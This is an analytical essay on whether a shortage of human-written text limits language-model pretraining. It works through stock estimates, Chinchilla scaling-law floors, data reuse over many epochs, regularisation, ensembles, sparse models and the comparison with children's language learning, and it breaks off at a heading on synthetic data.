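The worldwide total is spread unevenly across languages. Chinese accounts for 1.3 percent of web content, compared with nearly half for English, 6 percent for Spanish and 5 percent for Japanese, according to W3Techs figures reported in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026). At 1.3 percent, the indexed web's 510 trillion tokens would include 6.6 trillion tokens of raw Chinese text. If 10 to 40 percent survives filtering, between 0.7 and 2.7 trillion tokens remain. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, so a Chinese developer working at that scale has to rely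 mainly on other languages or other kinds of data.

That estimate probably understates how much is written in Chinese. W3Techs counts websites, but much Chinese writing is inside apps such as WeChat and Douyin, whose owners do not share their data with outside developers, as Stan notes. Chinese publishers have also started to ban AI training on their work.

In June 2026 China's National Data Administration published a draft plan to increase the supply of training data, with validated datasets by 2028 in fields such as manufacturing, energy, finance, healthcare and education. *The world faces an AI data crunch* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the plan covers code, images, audio and video as well as text. Because it focuses on particular industries, the plan seems more likely to produce specialised records than the broad everyday prose that pretraining uses in bulk.

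### Text that exists but is out of reach

Much of what people write is inaccessible to web crawlers. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and messaging apps such as WhatsApp each hold on the order of a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens.

The team extrapolated the platform figure from four sites, dividing the estimated amount of text on each by that site's share of web traffic. Scaling up from Facebook's 100 trillion tokens gave 3,000 trillion for all platforms together, while scaling up from Reddit's text gave 140 trillion. The geometric mean of the four results is 760 trillion, which the team considers accurate only to within a factor of about ten.

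One estimate for messaging starts from the 100 billion messages a day that Meta's apps handled in 2020. The average message in a WhatsApp sample had 5.66 words, which was converted to 4.5 tokens, or 165 trillion tokens a year. This conversion mistakenly multiplies by 0.8 words per token instead of dividing. Dividing gives 7.1 tokens per message and about 260 trillion tokens a year. The stock exceeds a quadrillion tokens with either figure. Email might add another 625 trillion tokens if a tenth of all emails are unique.

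A generous estimate for the indexed web, plus a quadrillion tokens from platforms and another quadrillion from messaging, comes to 3 quadrillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so fast.

Developers are unlikely to get even that much. People wrote the messages without expecting anyone to train a model on them, so Villalobos and colleagues call using them a grave violation of privacy that would probably lead to legal action. A model can also repeat personal details from its training data. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so Meta cannot read them on its own servers. The quality of the text is also doubtful because many posts are short. In the team's figures, the average tweet has about 7 tokens and the average Facebook comment 26.

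Ownership is another obstacle, because rival companies hold the text and no single training run is likely to draw on all of it. Each company can still use its own share, and several social-media firms told Nature in 2024 that they train on their users' material. Meta said it used audio and images collected by its Quest headsets. Policies differ even between companies that handle the same kind of conversation. Zoom's terms ruled out training on customers' calls, while the transcription service Otter trained on recordings and transcripts after removing identifying details.

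## What do a larger model and cheaper chips buy when the text is fixed?

Suppose a developer had gathered the whole effective stock of 300 trillion tokens and then bought ten times as many chips. Under the square-root rule, it would need about three times as much text, which does not exist. The 300 trillion already includes useful rereading, so the developer would build a larger model. Lovelace and colleagues found that, beyond a certain point, this is a better use of extra compute than more passes through the same text.

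### The penalty that stays

In the Chinchilla law, hold D fixed and let N grow without limit. The size penalty A/N^α shrinks to zero, and the loss approaches

L = E + B/D^β

The remaining penalty, B/D^β, does not contain N, so using more compute to train a larger model does not reduce it. Conversely, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) point out in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* that the loss of a model of fixed size cannot fall below E + A/N^α, however much new text it is trained on.

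Developers have already tried making models larger while training them on roughly the same amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues list four models from before Chinchilla that ranged from 175 billion to 530 billion parameters but were all trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla, a smaller model trained on more text, beat all four on a wide range of tests. By the corrected formula, a model trained on 300 billion tokens would need about 2.2 trillion parameters and nearly seven times as much compute to match Chinchilla's loss.

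At 300 trillion tokens the two sets of constants give different floors:

- Original constants: 410.7/(3 × 10^14)^0.2849 = 0.031
- Corrected constants: 2085.43/(3 × 10^14)^0.3658 = 0.011

For comparison, the text penalty for Chinchilla was 0.075 with the corrected constants. A run on 300 trillion tokens would come close to the lowest loss the formula allows, and a larger model could remove only part of the remaining gap.

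### How much ordinary scaling is an infinite model worth?

A loss of 0.011 is hard to interpret by itself, so the table below converts it into compute. The starting point is a 20-to-1 run on the full stock of text, with 15 trillion parameters and 2.7 × 10^28 operations. The table compares two ways of using more compute. In the first, the text stays fixed and only the model grows. In the second, called balanced, text and model grow together at 20 to 1, as if more text existed. Excess loss is the loss above E under the corrected constants. The last two columns show how much balanced compute would have given the same loss as the larger model.

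| Compute | Parameters, text fixed | Excess loss, text fixed | Excess loss, balanced | Worth (corrected) | Worth (original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 15 trillion | 0.0232 | 0.0232 | 1× | 1× |
| 10× | 150 trillion | 0.0162 | 0.0154 | 7.4× | 3.4× |
| 100× | 1,500 trillion | 0.0131 | 0.0102 | 25× | 6.4× |
| 1,000× | 15,000 trillion | 0.0117 | 0.0068 | 46× | 8.8× |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.0106 | 0 | 83× | 12× |

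Under the corrected constants, the first tenfold increase in compute loses little from the lack of new text, but returns drop quickly after that. If compute grows fivefold a year, it takes 4.3 years to rise a thousandfold. With fixed text, that increase improves the model only as much as 2.4 years of balanced growth in model size and text would have. A firm with many customers would stop enlarging its model well before the bottom of the table, because larger models cost more to run.

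Epoch AI made a similar calculation with what it calls a toy model, also at 300 trillion tokens. It found that larger models could deliver the equivalent of up to another 100-fold increase in compute under compute-optimal scaling before the gains level off. The corrected constants give a similar figure, 83-fold, while the original ones give barely 10-fold.

Most of that gap comes from the starting point. Under the original constants, 20 tokens per parameter is far from the best ratio at this scale. The best model for 300 trillion tokens would have about 2.3 trillion parameters, so the 15-trillion-parameter model has already collected much of the gain from being large. A fairer comparison starts each law from its own optimum. The condition for compute-optimal training makes the size penalty there β/α times the text penalty, so the total excess is (1 + β/α) times the text penalty. An infinite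 model leaves only the text penalty. To do as well, a balanced run must shrink its whole excess by the factor 1 + β/α. That takes (1 + β/α)^(1/β) times the text and (1 + β/α)^(1/α) times the parameters, so the compute rises by

(1 + β/α)^(1/α + 1/β)

This gives a multiple of 51 for the original constants and 56 for the corrected ones. The multiple doesn't depend on the size of the stock, so it would be the same for 30 trillion tokens. But the amount of compute being multiplied differs between the two laws. The optimal run on 300 trillion tokens takes 4 × 10^27 operations under the original constants and 4 × 10^28 under the corrected ones.

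### Why the answer depends so much on the fit

When α and β are equal, the multiple simplifies to 4^(1/α), which is about 50 for an exponent of 0.35 and about 1,000 for an exponent of 0.2. An infinite model halves the excess loss in both cases. The multiple is larger for the smaller exponent because ordinary scaling is slower and needs more compute to achieve the same halving, so a large multiple is not especially good news.

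Results vary widely between fits. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the law to C4, a collection of cleaned web pages, with the two exponents set equal. Qin and colleagues fitted it to their own training runs, using models with 14 million to 600 million parameters. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) quotes exponents that Merrill and other colleagues measured on three newer families of models. The last column gives the result of applying the formula above to each pair of exponents.

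| Fit | α | β | Balanced compute that matches an infinite model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.285 | 51× |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 56× |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.353 | 51× |
| Qin and colleagues | 0.283 | 0.435 | 230× |
| Newer family 1, in Hao and Merrill | 0.25 | 0.21 | 210× |
| Newer family 2, in Hao and Merrill | 0.23 | 0.22 | 390× |
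| Newer family 3, in Hao and Merrill | 0.18 | 0.23 | 3,500× |

The corrected fit is better than the original, but it is still imprecise. Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of E at 0.03, nearly three times the text penalty of 0.011 at 300 trillion tokens. They also left out five unusual runs. Adding them to the other 240 raises β to 0.452 and cuts that penalty to 0.004.

Even the way researchers count parameters matters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* added or subtracted up to about 40 million parameters from every model's count, as might happen if one researcher includes the parameters that encode the vocabulary and another leaves them out. The fitted α moved between 0.20 and 0.48, while β hardly changed. With β at 0.366, that range of α moves the multiple from 15 to over 3,000. (The test is a harsh one, since the smallest model had only 42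 million parameters.)

All of these estimates extrapolate far beyond the runs behind the Chinchilla law. Those runs used at most 500 billion tokens, one six-hundredth of the stock, and a run on the full stock would take over half a million times the compute of the largest one. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions get worse as the gap in compute widens between the runs used to fit it and the run being predicted.

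Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, tested how tightly training runs constrain the scaling law's forecasts. They fitted the law in the usual way to each of four published sets of runs, including those Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered. Then they searched for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well, and compared the forecasts at 300 times the largest training compute. The most optimistic and most pessimistic forecasts of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of that spread arises because the fitting software stops before it reaches the best fit. But in an artificial example, the forecasts from two fits within 1 percent of the best possible one still differed by a factor of 75.

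I would therefore treat "about two orders of magnitude" as a rough guess that could easily be off by a factor of ten. The floor is also an assumption of the formula. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that larger models extract more from limited data. If that held at very large scale, the floor would fall somewhat as models grew, and the table above would be too pessimistic.

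### Size and text as complements

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If a restaurant's cooks become 10 percent more expensive relative to its ovens, the owner will want more ovens per cook to make the same number of meals. If the best number of ovens per cook rises by 5 percent, σ is about 0.5. The elasticity is zero for left and right shoes, because a spare left shoe is useless at any price, and very high for butter and margarine. Inputs with σ below 1 are complements, and those with σ of 1 or more are substitutes.

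For a language model the inputs are parameters and tokens, and the output is a given loss. In an appendix, Hao and Merrill derive σ from the Chinchilla law. An extra parameter lowers the loss by αA/N^(α+1), and an extra token lowers it by βB/D^(β+1). Their ratio, R, is the number of tokens that one more parameter can replace. If α and β are equal, it simplifies to

R = (A/B) × (D/N)^(1+α)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

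ln(D/N) = ln R/(1 + α) + constant

The elasticity is the percentage change in D/N for each percentage change in R, so

σ = 1/(1 + α)

Hao and Merrill use the average of the two original exponents, 0.312, and get 0.76. The corrected exponents give 0.74. So if an extra token became twice as expensive relative to an extra parameter, the cheapest way to reach a given loss would use about 1.7 times as many parameters per token (2^0.76).

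The form of the Chinchilla formula makes model size and text complements, because 1/(1 + α) is less than 1 for any positive α. Fitting the formula to experiments only determines how strongly they complement each other. The floor follows from the same property, since if size and text were substitutes, enough of one could make up for any shortage of the other.

With a value of 0.76, a larger model can make up for a small shortage of text fairly easily. The next table, calculated with the corrected constants, shows how large a model trained on less text must be to match the 15-trillion-parameter model trained on 300 trillion tokens.

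| Text | Parameters needed | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| 300 trillion tokens | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10^28 |
| 150 trillion | 33 trillion | 3.0 × 10^28 |
| 75 trillion | 150 trillion | 6.8 × 10^28 |
| 37.5 trillion | 110,000 trillion | 2.5 × 10^31 |
| 35 trillion or less | No size is enough | – |

Halving the text requires only 11 percent more compute, which supports the case for using more chips to make up for less text. The increase is small partly because the best model size under the corrected constants is somewhat larger than 15 trillion parameters even before the text is halved. A quarter of the text requires two and a half times the compute, and an eighth requires about 900 times. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens are fewer than the amount in the table's last row. If the formula holds, a developer that used no more text than that could not match the larger run with any number of chips.

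### Cheaper chips, better models and better use of text

News about "more efficient AI" can refer to three different improvements, and only one of them lowers the text penalty. Hao and Merrill keep them apart in their profit model, and the same can be done with the Chinchilla law. Let H be hardware efficiency, the number of operations that a dollar buys, and M the training budget in dollars. Let p be parameter efficiency, so that a model with N parameters performs like an older design with pN. Let q be data efficiency, so that D tokens teach the model as much as qD tokens did under the older method. Then

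L = E + A/(pN)^α + B/(qD)^β, where N = HM/(6D)

H appears only in the equation for N. A better chip does the same arithmetic for less money, so the developer can afford a larger model but has no more text to train it on. Greater parameter efficiency, like a larger model, reduces the size penalty. Here is what a tenfold improvement in each would do for the 300-trillion-token run, with the budget and everything else unchanged.

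| Tenfold improvement in | Size penalty | Text penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0126 | 0.0106 | 0.0232 |
| Hardware efficiency | 0.0057 | 0.0106 | 0.0162 |
| Parameter efficiency | 0.0057 | 0.0106 | 0.0162 |
| Data efficiency | 0.0126 | 0.0045 | 0.0171 |
| Hardware and data efficiency | 0.0057 | 0.0045 | 0.0102 |

At this starting point, better hardware helps slightly more than better data efficiency. But hardware improvements alone can never bring the total below 0.0106, and data efficiency improvements alone can never bring it below 0.0126. The two are complements, so progress in either makes further progress in the other more useful.

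Chips also get cheaper too slowly to account for the fivefold annual growth in training compute, most of which has to come from spending more. According to the Epoch AI trend figures that Hao and Merrill use, a dollar buys 1.37 times as many operations each year as it did the year before. At that rate, a developer with a constant budget would wait about seven years for the tenfold improvement in the table.

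Published measures of algorithmic progress tend to combine parameter efficiency and data efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines one common measure, the compute-equivalent gain, as how much less compute a new method needs to match an old one. A method can score well on this measure by making better use of parameters while needing just as much text. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) uses the measure that matters for a text shortage, which is how much more data a fixed reference method would need to reach the same loss as the new one.

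The fivefold saving that Kim and colleagues estimated is a data-efficiency gain of this kind. If it carried over to 300 trillion tokens, it would lower the text penalty from 0.0106 to 0.0059. Whether it would carry over is very uncertain, because their experiments used 1.5 million times less text.

*Will we run out of data?* cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 2.5 each year, but says nobody knows precisely how much of this comes from using data more efficiently. Hao and Merrill assume that the gain is split evenly between better use of parameters and better use of data. If the split is close to even, data efficiency is growing much faster than the web. If most of the gain comes from better use of parameters, it does little to reduce the text penalty.

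### Do sparse models change the picture?

Many recent models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, are mixtures of experts. They replace some of the large blocks in an ordinary (dense) model with many smaller blocks called experts, and a router picks a few of these for each token. Only the active parameters, meaning those used for a given token, count towards training compute, so a developer can add many parameters without a proportional increase in compute.

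Sparse models need less compute to reduce the size penalty. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fits a law for these models and finds that greater sparsity lowers the best achievable loss at every compute budget it examined. The law's predictions for runs left out of the fit were within half a percent. It has extra terms for sparsity and for its interaction with the total number of parameters, but text still enters only through a separate term, b/D^β. In that law, neither more experts nor more ordinary parameters can remove the floor that a fixed amount of text puts on the loss.

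*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from theory, which is that adding experts mainly changes the constants in the scaling law and leaves the exponents the same as a dense model's. A change in the constants can still be worth a lot of money, but it doesn't change how quickly returns diminish.

*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) leaves more room for an effect on text, because it lets all the constants of the law vary with the number of experts. But the earlier findings it builds on are discouraging for a developer short of text. The advantage of a mixture of experts shrinks as the model grows if the number of tokens is fixed, and grows with the number of tokens if the model size is fixed. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) found that sparse models beat dense ones on all-new text but fell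 behind when training repeated a small amount of text many times. Sparse models can approach the text floor with less compute, but they seem to need plenty of distinct text to keep their advantage.

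## How far can the same text be reused?

A developer who runs out of new text can train on the old text again, but overfitting limits how many times this works. A model gets better at predicting its training text partly by learning patterns that also hold in other text, and partly by memorising details of particular documents, such as which surname follows a first name on one web page. Only the patterns reduce its error on new text. After enough passes through the training text, the model has learned most of the patterns it can and mainly memorises. Its error on the training text keeps falling, while its error on new text levels off and then rises.

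### What a repeated token is worth

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* provides the best-known formula for the value of repeated text and covers more than 400 models, trained for up to 1,500 passes over their data. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained on four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5 percent higher than that of a model of the same size trained on one pass over 178 billion different tokens.

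The formula assumes that each further reading of a token is worth a fixed fraction of the reading before it. Adding up these values gives the effective data, D′, which is the amount of new text that would have taught the model as much:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repeats, or epochs minus one. The constant R*, which is 15.4 in the 2023 fit, sets how fast repeats lose their value. When R is small, D′ is close to U × (1 + R), so repeated tokens count almost in full. D′ cannot exceed U × (1 + R*), or 16.4 times the unique text, however large R becomes.

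With 10 trillion unique tokens and four epochs, R is 3 and

D′ = 10 + 10 × 15.4 × (1 − e^(−3/15.4)) ≈ 37 trillion tokens

A model that trains on the same 10 trillion tokens four times processes 40 trillion in total and learns as much as it would from 37 trillion new ones. If it trains on them 40 times, it processes 400 trillion but learns only as much as it would from 152 trillion new ones. By the fortieth pass, it learns 8 percent as much from each token as it would from a new one.

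The constant varies between sets of experiments. Lovelace and colleagues got 7.8 from their own runs with ordinary settings and 24 when they refitted the 2023 runs. The table shows how much effective data 10 trillion unique tokens provide under each value.

| Epochs | Tokens processed | R* = 7.8 | R* = 15.4 | R* = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 trillion | 35 trillion | 37 trillion | 38 trillion |
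| 16 | 160 trillion | 76 trillion | 106 trillion | 121 trillion |
| 40 | 400 trillion | 87 trillion | 152 trillion | 202 trillion |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 88 trillion | 164 trillion | 248 trillion |

The three versions nearly agree at four epochs but differ by more than a factor of two at 40. Even the lowest figure for 40 epochs may be too high, because the formula cannot produce a rise in loss. The 2023 team acknowledged that the formula badly underestimates the loss of runs that overfit, including some with 44 epochs, and left most such runs out of the fit. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared runs on repeated text with a single pass over the same text, and about a quarter of the repeated runs ended with a higher loss.

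### A separate penalty for overfitting

Lovelace and colleagues deal with this by counting repeated tokens in full and adding a penalty for overfitting:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The penalty grows with the number of repeats and the number of parameters per unique token, since a larger model can memorise more. P is a fitted constant. A more detailed version has four constants in the penalty, which then grows faster than linearly with R.

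Lovelace and colleagues tested the detailed version with 500 million unique tokens and a budget of 2 × 10^19 operations. They calculated the best model size and number of epochs under three laws, then trained a model for each. They report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, and the table shows their results converted back to loss.

| Law | Parameters | Epochs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as new text | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
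| Effective data | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
| Overfitting penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

The largest model, trained for the fewest epochs, performed best. The 2023 paper had recommended nearly the opposite, increasing epochs somewhat faster than parameters. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the 2023 paper's Chinchilla constants, which came from another laboratory's runs. When they refitted those constants to the 2023 paper's own single-epoch runs, its formula also favoured larger models.

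How many epochs a larger model can use depends on whether the text grows with it. With 1 billion unique tokens, Chai and Xiong found that the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When they gave larger models proportionally more text, the best number barely changed. A second pass was worth 87 to 102 percent of new text in all their main runs. They also estimated the number of epochs at which repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as new ones:

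critical epochs ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

This gives five to six epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and about 11 at 300. Developers who overtrain small models can therefore reuse text more often than those who follow the 20-to-1 rule.

The order of the text matters too. Repeating one portion of the data several times before moving on to the next did much more harm than spreading the repeats across the whole training run.

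### Weight decay, ensembles and distillation

Changes to training that discourage memorising are called regularisation. The most common is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each update. A parameter stays large only if the training text keeps pushing it away from zero. Patterns that recur in many documents do this, while a detail from one document tends to fade.

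Kim and colleagues tested how far regularisation could go on 200 million tokens of web text with no limit on compute. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, their model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they had tuned the number of epochs for each. They then tuned weight decay as well and found that the two largest models needed a value of 3.2, more than 30 times the usual one. Loss now fell steadily with size, following

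L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions of parameters. On this fit, even an infinitely large model would not get below 3.43.

The team reached a lower loss with ensembles. An ensemble is a group of models that developers train separately on the same text, from different random starting points, and then combine by averaging their predictions. This may help because each model picks up different useful features of the text. The team estimated that an ensemble of unlimited 300-million-parameter models would reach a loss of 3.27. To get that low, each model needed more epochs and less weight decay than was best for a single model.

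| Method, on 200 million tokens | Estimated best loss | Data saving |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with tuned size and epochs | 3.75 | 1× |
| One model of unlimited size, tuned weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29× |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.27 | Not given |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 | 5.17× |

The last three losses are extrapolations. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each and reduced the text needed by a factor of 3.75. The standard method in this comparison already repeats the text, so the savings would be in addition to the allowance for repetition in the estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens.

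Extra computing power did make up for missing text in this experiment, but the amount needed was very large. With the 16 epochs that the team's rule of thumb gives for each member, the five-model ensemble took about 1.3 × 10^20 operations, about 11,000 times as many as a compute-optimal single pass over the same text would take. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it takes nearly six years to grow by that factor.

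An ensemble of eight models also takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members. Distillation avoids this by training a single model, the student, to imitate the ensemble. Kim and colleagues had eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, mixed it with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new model of the same size on the mixture. The student reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model trained directly. The developer still needs the compute to train the ensemble first.

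The team also tried some of these methods while further training an existing model, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, on mathematics text. They averaged the scores from three mathematics tests.

| Further training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3 |
| 4 billion tokens, original settings | 30.6 |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches | 34.5 |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches and several epochs | 35.8 |
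| The same, with an ensemble of eight | 40.6 |
| 73 billion tokens, original settings | 39.2 |

The ensemble, trained on 4 billion tokens, beat a model trained on 73 billion, about 18 times as much text. But Kim and colleagues improved the settings only for the runs on 4 billion tokens. Smaller batches alone added almost four points in those runs and might have helped the larger run too, so the comparison probably overstates how much text the ensemble saves.

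### Hiding words, and the apparent lead of diffusion models

Another way to discourage memorising is to hide some of the text. A diffusion language model learns by filling in tokens hidden at random in a passage, while an ordinary (autoregressive) model predicts each token from the ones before it. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reported that diffusion models do better when text is scarce, which suggested that switching to them might ease a shortage.

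Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, suspected that the ordinary models in such comparisons had too little weight decay. They trained both kinds on 100 million unique tokens. These are the losses for models with 257 million parameters:

| | Usual weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion model | 3.60 | 3.48 |

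Strong weight decay removed the diffusion model's lead, and the results were similar at two other sizes. The method for scoring diffusion models gives only an upper limit on their loss, so the remaining gap does not prove that ordinary models are better.

Hiding tokens still helped a little. Xu and colleagues kept the strong weight decay and trained ordinary models on each passage twice, once intact and once with random tokens hidden. At 1.4 billion parameters, the loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the method has the same effect as having about 1.3 times as much unique text, but it requires a second pass through the model at every training step.

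### Can a model be too large for its text?

Kim and colleagues found that larger models kept getting better on the same text. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, propose a law under which a model can be too large for its text, even with unlimited compute. In the notation used here it is

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/D^β + cN^γ/U^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing and gives every token the same probability. The three parts of h are penalties for a model that is too small, for too little training, and for overfitting. D counts all the tokens processed, including repeats, so unlimited compute can shrink b/D^β to zero. That leaves one penalty that falls as the model grows and one that rises. Their sum is lowest at

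N* = (αaU^δ/(γc))^(1/(α+γ))

and any model larger than N* has a higher loss.

The two results are compatible once regularisation is taken into account. Bryant and Liu stress that each fit of their law holds for a single training recipe, including its regularisation. Kim and colleagues changed the recipe with model size, raising weight decay from 0.8 at 150 million parameters to 3.2 at 1.4 billion. When they kept it at the usual 0.1, they too found that the largest model did worse. Developers who leave the settings alone should therefore expect a size beyond which larger models do worse, while those who retune them for each model can postpone that point or perhaps avoid it. Theory for simpler statistical models also predicts steady improvement when regularisation is always set optimally.

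There is another reason to doubt that the turn matters much in practice. Bryant and Liu designed the formula so that an infinitely large model trained on finite text would learn nothing useful, so experiments can only show how soon the loss starts to rise. In their fit to TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, γ is 0.032, so a model ten times larger has an overfitting penalty only 8 percent higher. Their constants put N*, the model size at which loss starts to rise, at about 450 million parameters for 2.2 million tokens, or roughly 200 parameters per token. Kim and colleagues tested no more than seven parameters per token. The formula does predict well, with the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 tests on runs left out of the fit, but many of those runs were far from the turning point.

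### Why heavy reuse takes so long

Training software updates the model's parameters after each batch of text. Large batches make it easy to use many chips, because each chip can work on a different part of the batch, but the updates have to happen one after another.

Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that small batches work better when text is repeated. With 1 billion unique tokens and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the best loss was 3.124 after 8 epochs with batches of 512 sequences, and 2.977 after 20 epochs with batches of 64. Small batches make each update noisier, and the noise probably acts as regularisation. Min lowered the loss further, to 2.946 after 32 epochs, by joining the documents into new sequences on every pass and by sharing and regularising the parameters that encode the vocabulary.

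Training with small batches takes many more updates, which must run one after another. Extrapolating from these experiments, Min estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion unique tokens could need more than 20 years of training to approach its best loss. A developer can use extra chips to speed up each update, or use larger batches and accept a higher loss. Min also tried several ways to combine the benefits of small batches with the speed of large ones, but none worked as clearly or consistently as the other changes. A developer that wants to reuse a large collection dozens of times may therefore run short of time even if it has plenty of chips.

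### From billions of tokens to trillions

Most of these experiments used fewer than 10 billion unique tokens, so the results may not hold for the amounts that large developers use. Lovelace and colleagues' two penalty formulas show how uncertain the extrapolation is. The next table uses their constants for ordinary weight decay to calculate the effect of going from one epoch to four, with 20 unique tokens per parameter. The benefit is the fall in the text penalty, and the harm is the overfitting penalty.

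| Unique tokens | Parameters | Benefit | Cost, simple formula | Cost, detailed formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 50 million | 0.32 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| 10 trillion | 500 billion | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.087 |

With 1 billion tokens, both formulas predict a clear gain from the extra epochs. With 10 trillion, the simple formula predicts a small gain and the detailed one predicts serious harm, although the detailed one fits the original experiments better. The 2023 comparison tested an intermediate scale, with an 8.7-billion-parameter model trained on 44 billion tokens four times. The simple formula predicts that this repetition increases the loss by 0.014, and the detailed one predicts 0.038. The measured increase was 0.5 percent, or about 0.01, so the simple formula looks safer for large runs.

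Researchers also disagree about whether larger collections can be repeated more times. The simple formula implies that the best number of epochs falls as text and model grow together, while Chai and Xiong found almost no change over the range they tested. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) reports that the useful number of epochs rose as the unique text increased from 0.2 billion to 2 billion tokens. The results may differ partly because the studies kept different things fixed, since adding text without enlarging the model also increases the amount of text per parameter.

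The case for training on the same text for two to four epochs is fairly strong. The different versions of the effective-data formula agree in that range, and the test on 44 billion tokens is the closest to real practice. There is no comparable evidence for 40 epochs on trillions of tokens, and the results on overfitting and training time both suggest that a developer should stop much earlier.

The fivefold saving from regularisation and ensembles is harder to judge. Kim and colleagues found roughly that saving at four amounts of text between 200 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves imply that it would stay about the same with more text. But 10 trillion tokens is over 6,000 times their largest amount, and extrapolations from such small experiments can be badly wrong. For example, Xu and colleagues' law fits similar experiments very well but gives a loss of 0.306 with unlimited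 text, while Kim and colleagues' fits give between 1.89 and 1.96. A loss of 0.306 means that a model would typically give the correct next token a probability of 74 percent, which is hard to believe for ordinary web text.

If the whole fivefold saving carried over, it would offset a little under two years of growth in training sets at the historical rate of 2.4-fold a year. That is a substantial delay, but developers would need further improvements of the same size to sustain that growth for longer.

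### The comparison with children

Children seem to show that much larger savings are possible. A 13-year-old may have encountered only about 100 million words, according to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026). Llama 3.1 trained on roughly 12 trillion, or 120,000 times as many. Some argue that if a brain can learn a language from so little, today's training methods are wasteful and a better one could make the shortage of text irrelevant.

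The usual reply is that children learn from much more than words, since they see and handle the things people talk about, and other people respond to what they say. Evolution has shaped the brain they start with, while a language model starts from random numbers. Children and models also learn different things. A 13-year-old can speak but doesn't know the law, medicine and chemistry that people expect from a chatbot. Better methods might teach grammar or reasoning from much less text, but they cannot recover a fact that is neither in the training data nor implied by it.

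The BabyLM Challenge tests what models can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. Its two standard tracks limit training text to 10 million or 100 million words, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026). *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains that the challenge aims to find more efficient training methods and to make experiments on models more relevant to human learning. The rules allow ten epochs, or passes through the training text, and set no limit on compute, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). The 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track was trained to fill in hidden words, and the choice of which words to hide changed during training.

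*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports results for the 100-million-word track. Its best model learns during training how to divide words into tokens. The table compares this model with the organisers' baseline, which has the same design as GPT-2.

| Test | Random guessing | Baseline | Best new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the grammatical sentence | 50.0 | 74.7 | 78.2 |
| Properties of everyday concepts | 50.0 | 55.9 | 57.8 |
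| Basic knowledge of the world | 50.0 | 54.4 | 55.4 |
| Keeping track of objects in a story | 20.0 | 16.9 | 22.3 |

The models learned a good deal of grammar from 100 million words, but they did little better than guessing on the other tests. The cap of ten epochs and the models' small size may hold them back. Kim and colleagues, who had no such cap, used 200 million tokens, or about 160 million words, which is not much more than a teenager has encountered. They estimate that with unlimited compute the loss would fall no lower than 3.17. At that loss, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 4 percent. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.97 corresponds to about 14 percent, although the comparison is rough because the test text and the tokenizers differ.

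## Can models produce their own training data?

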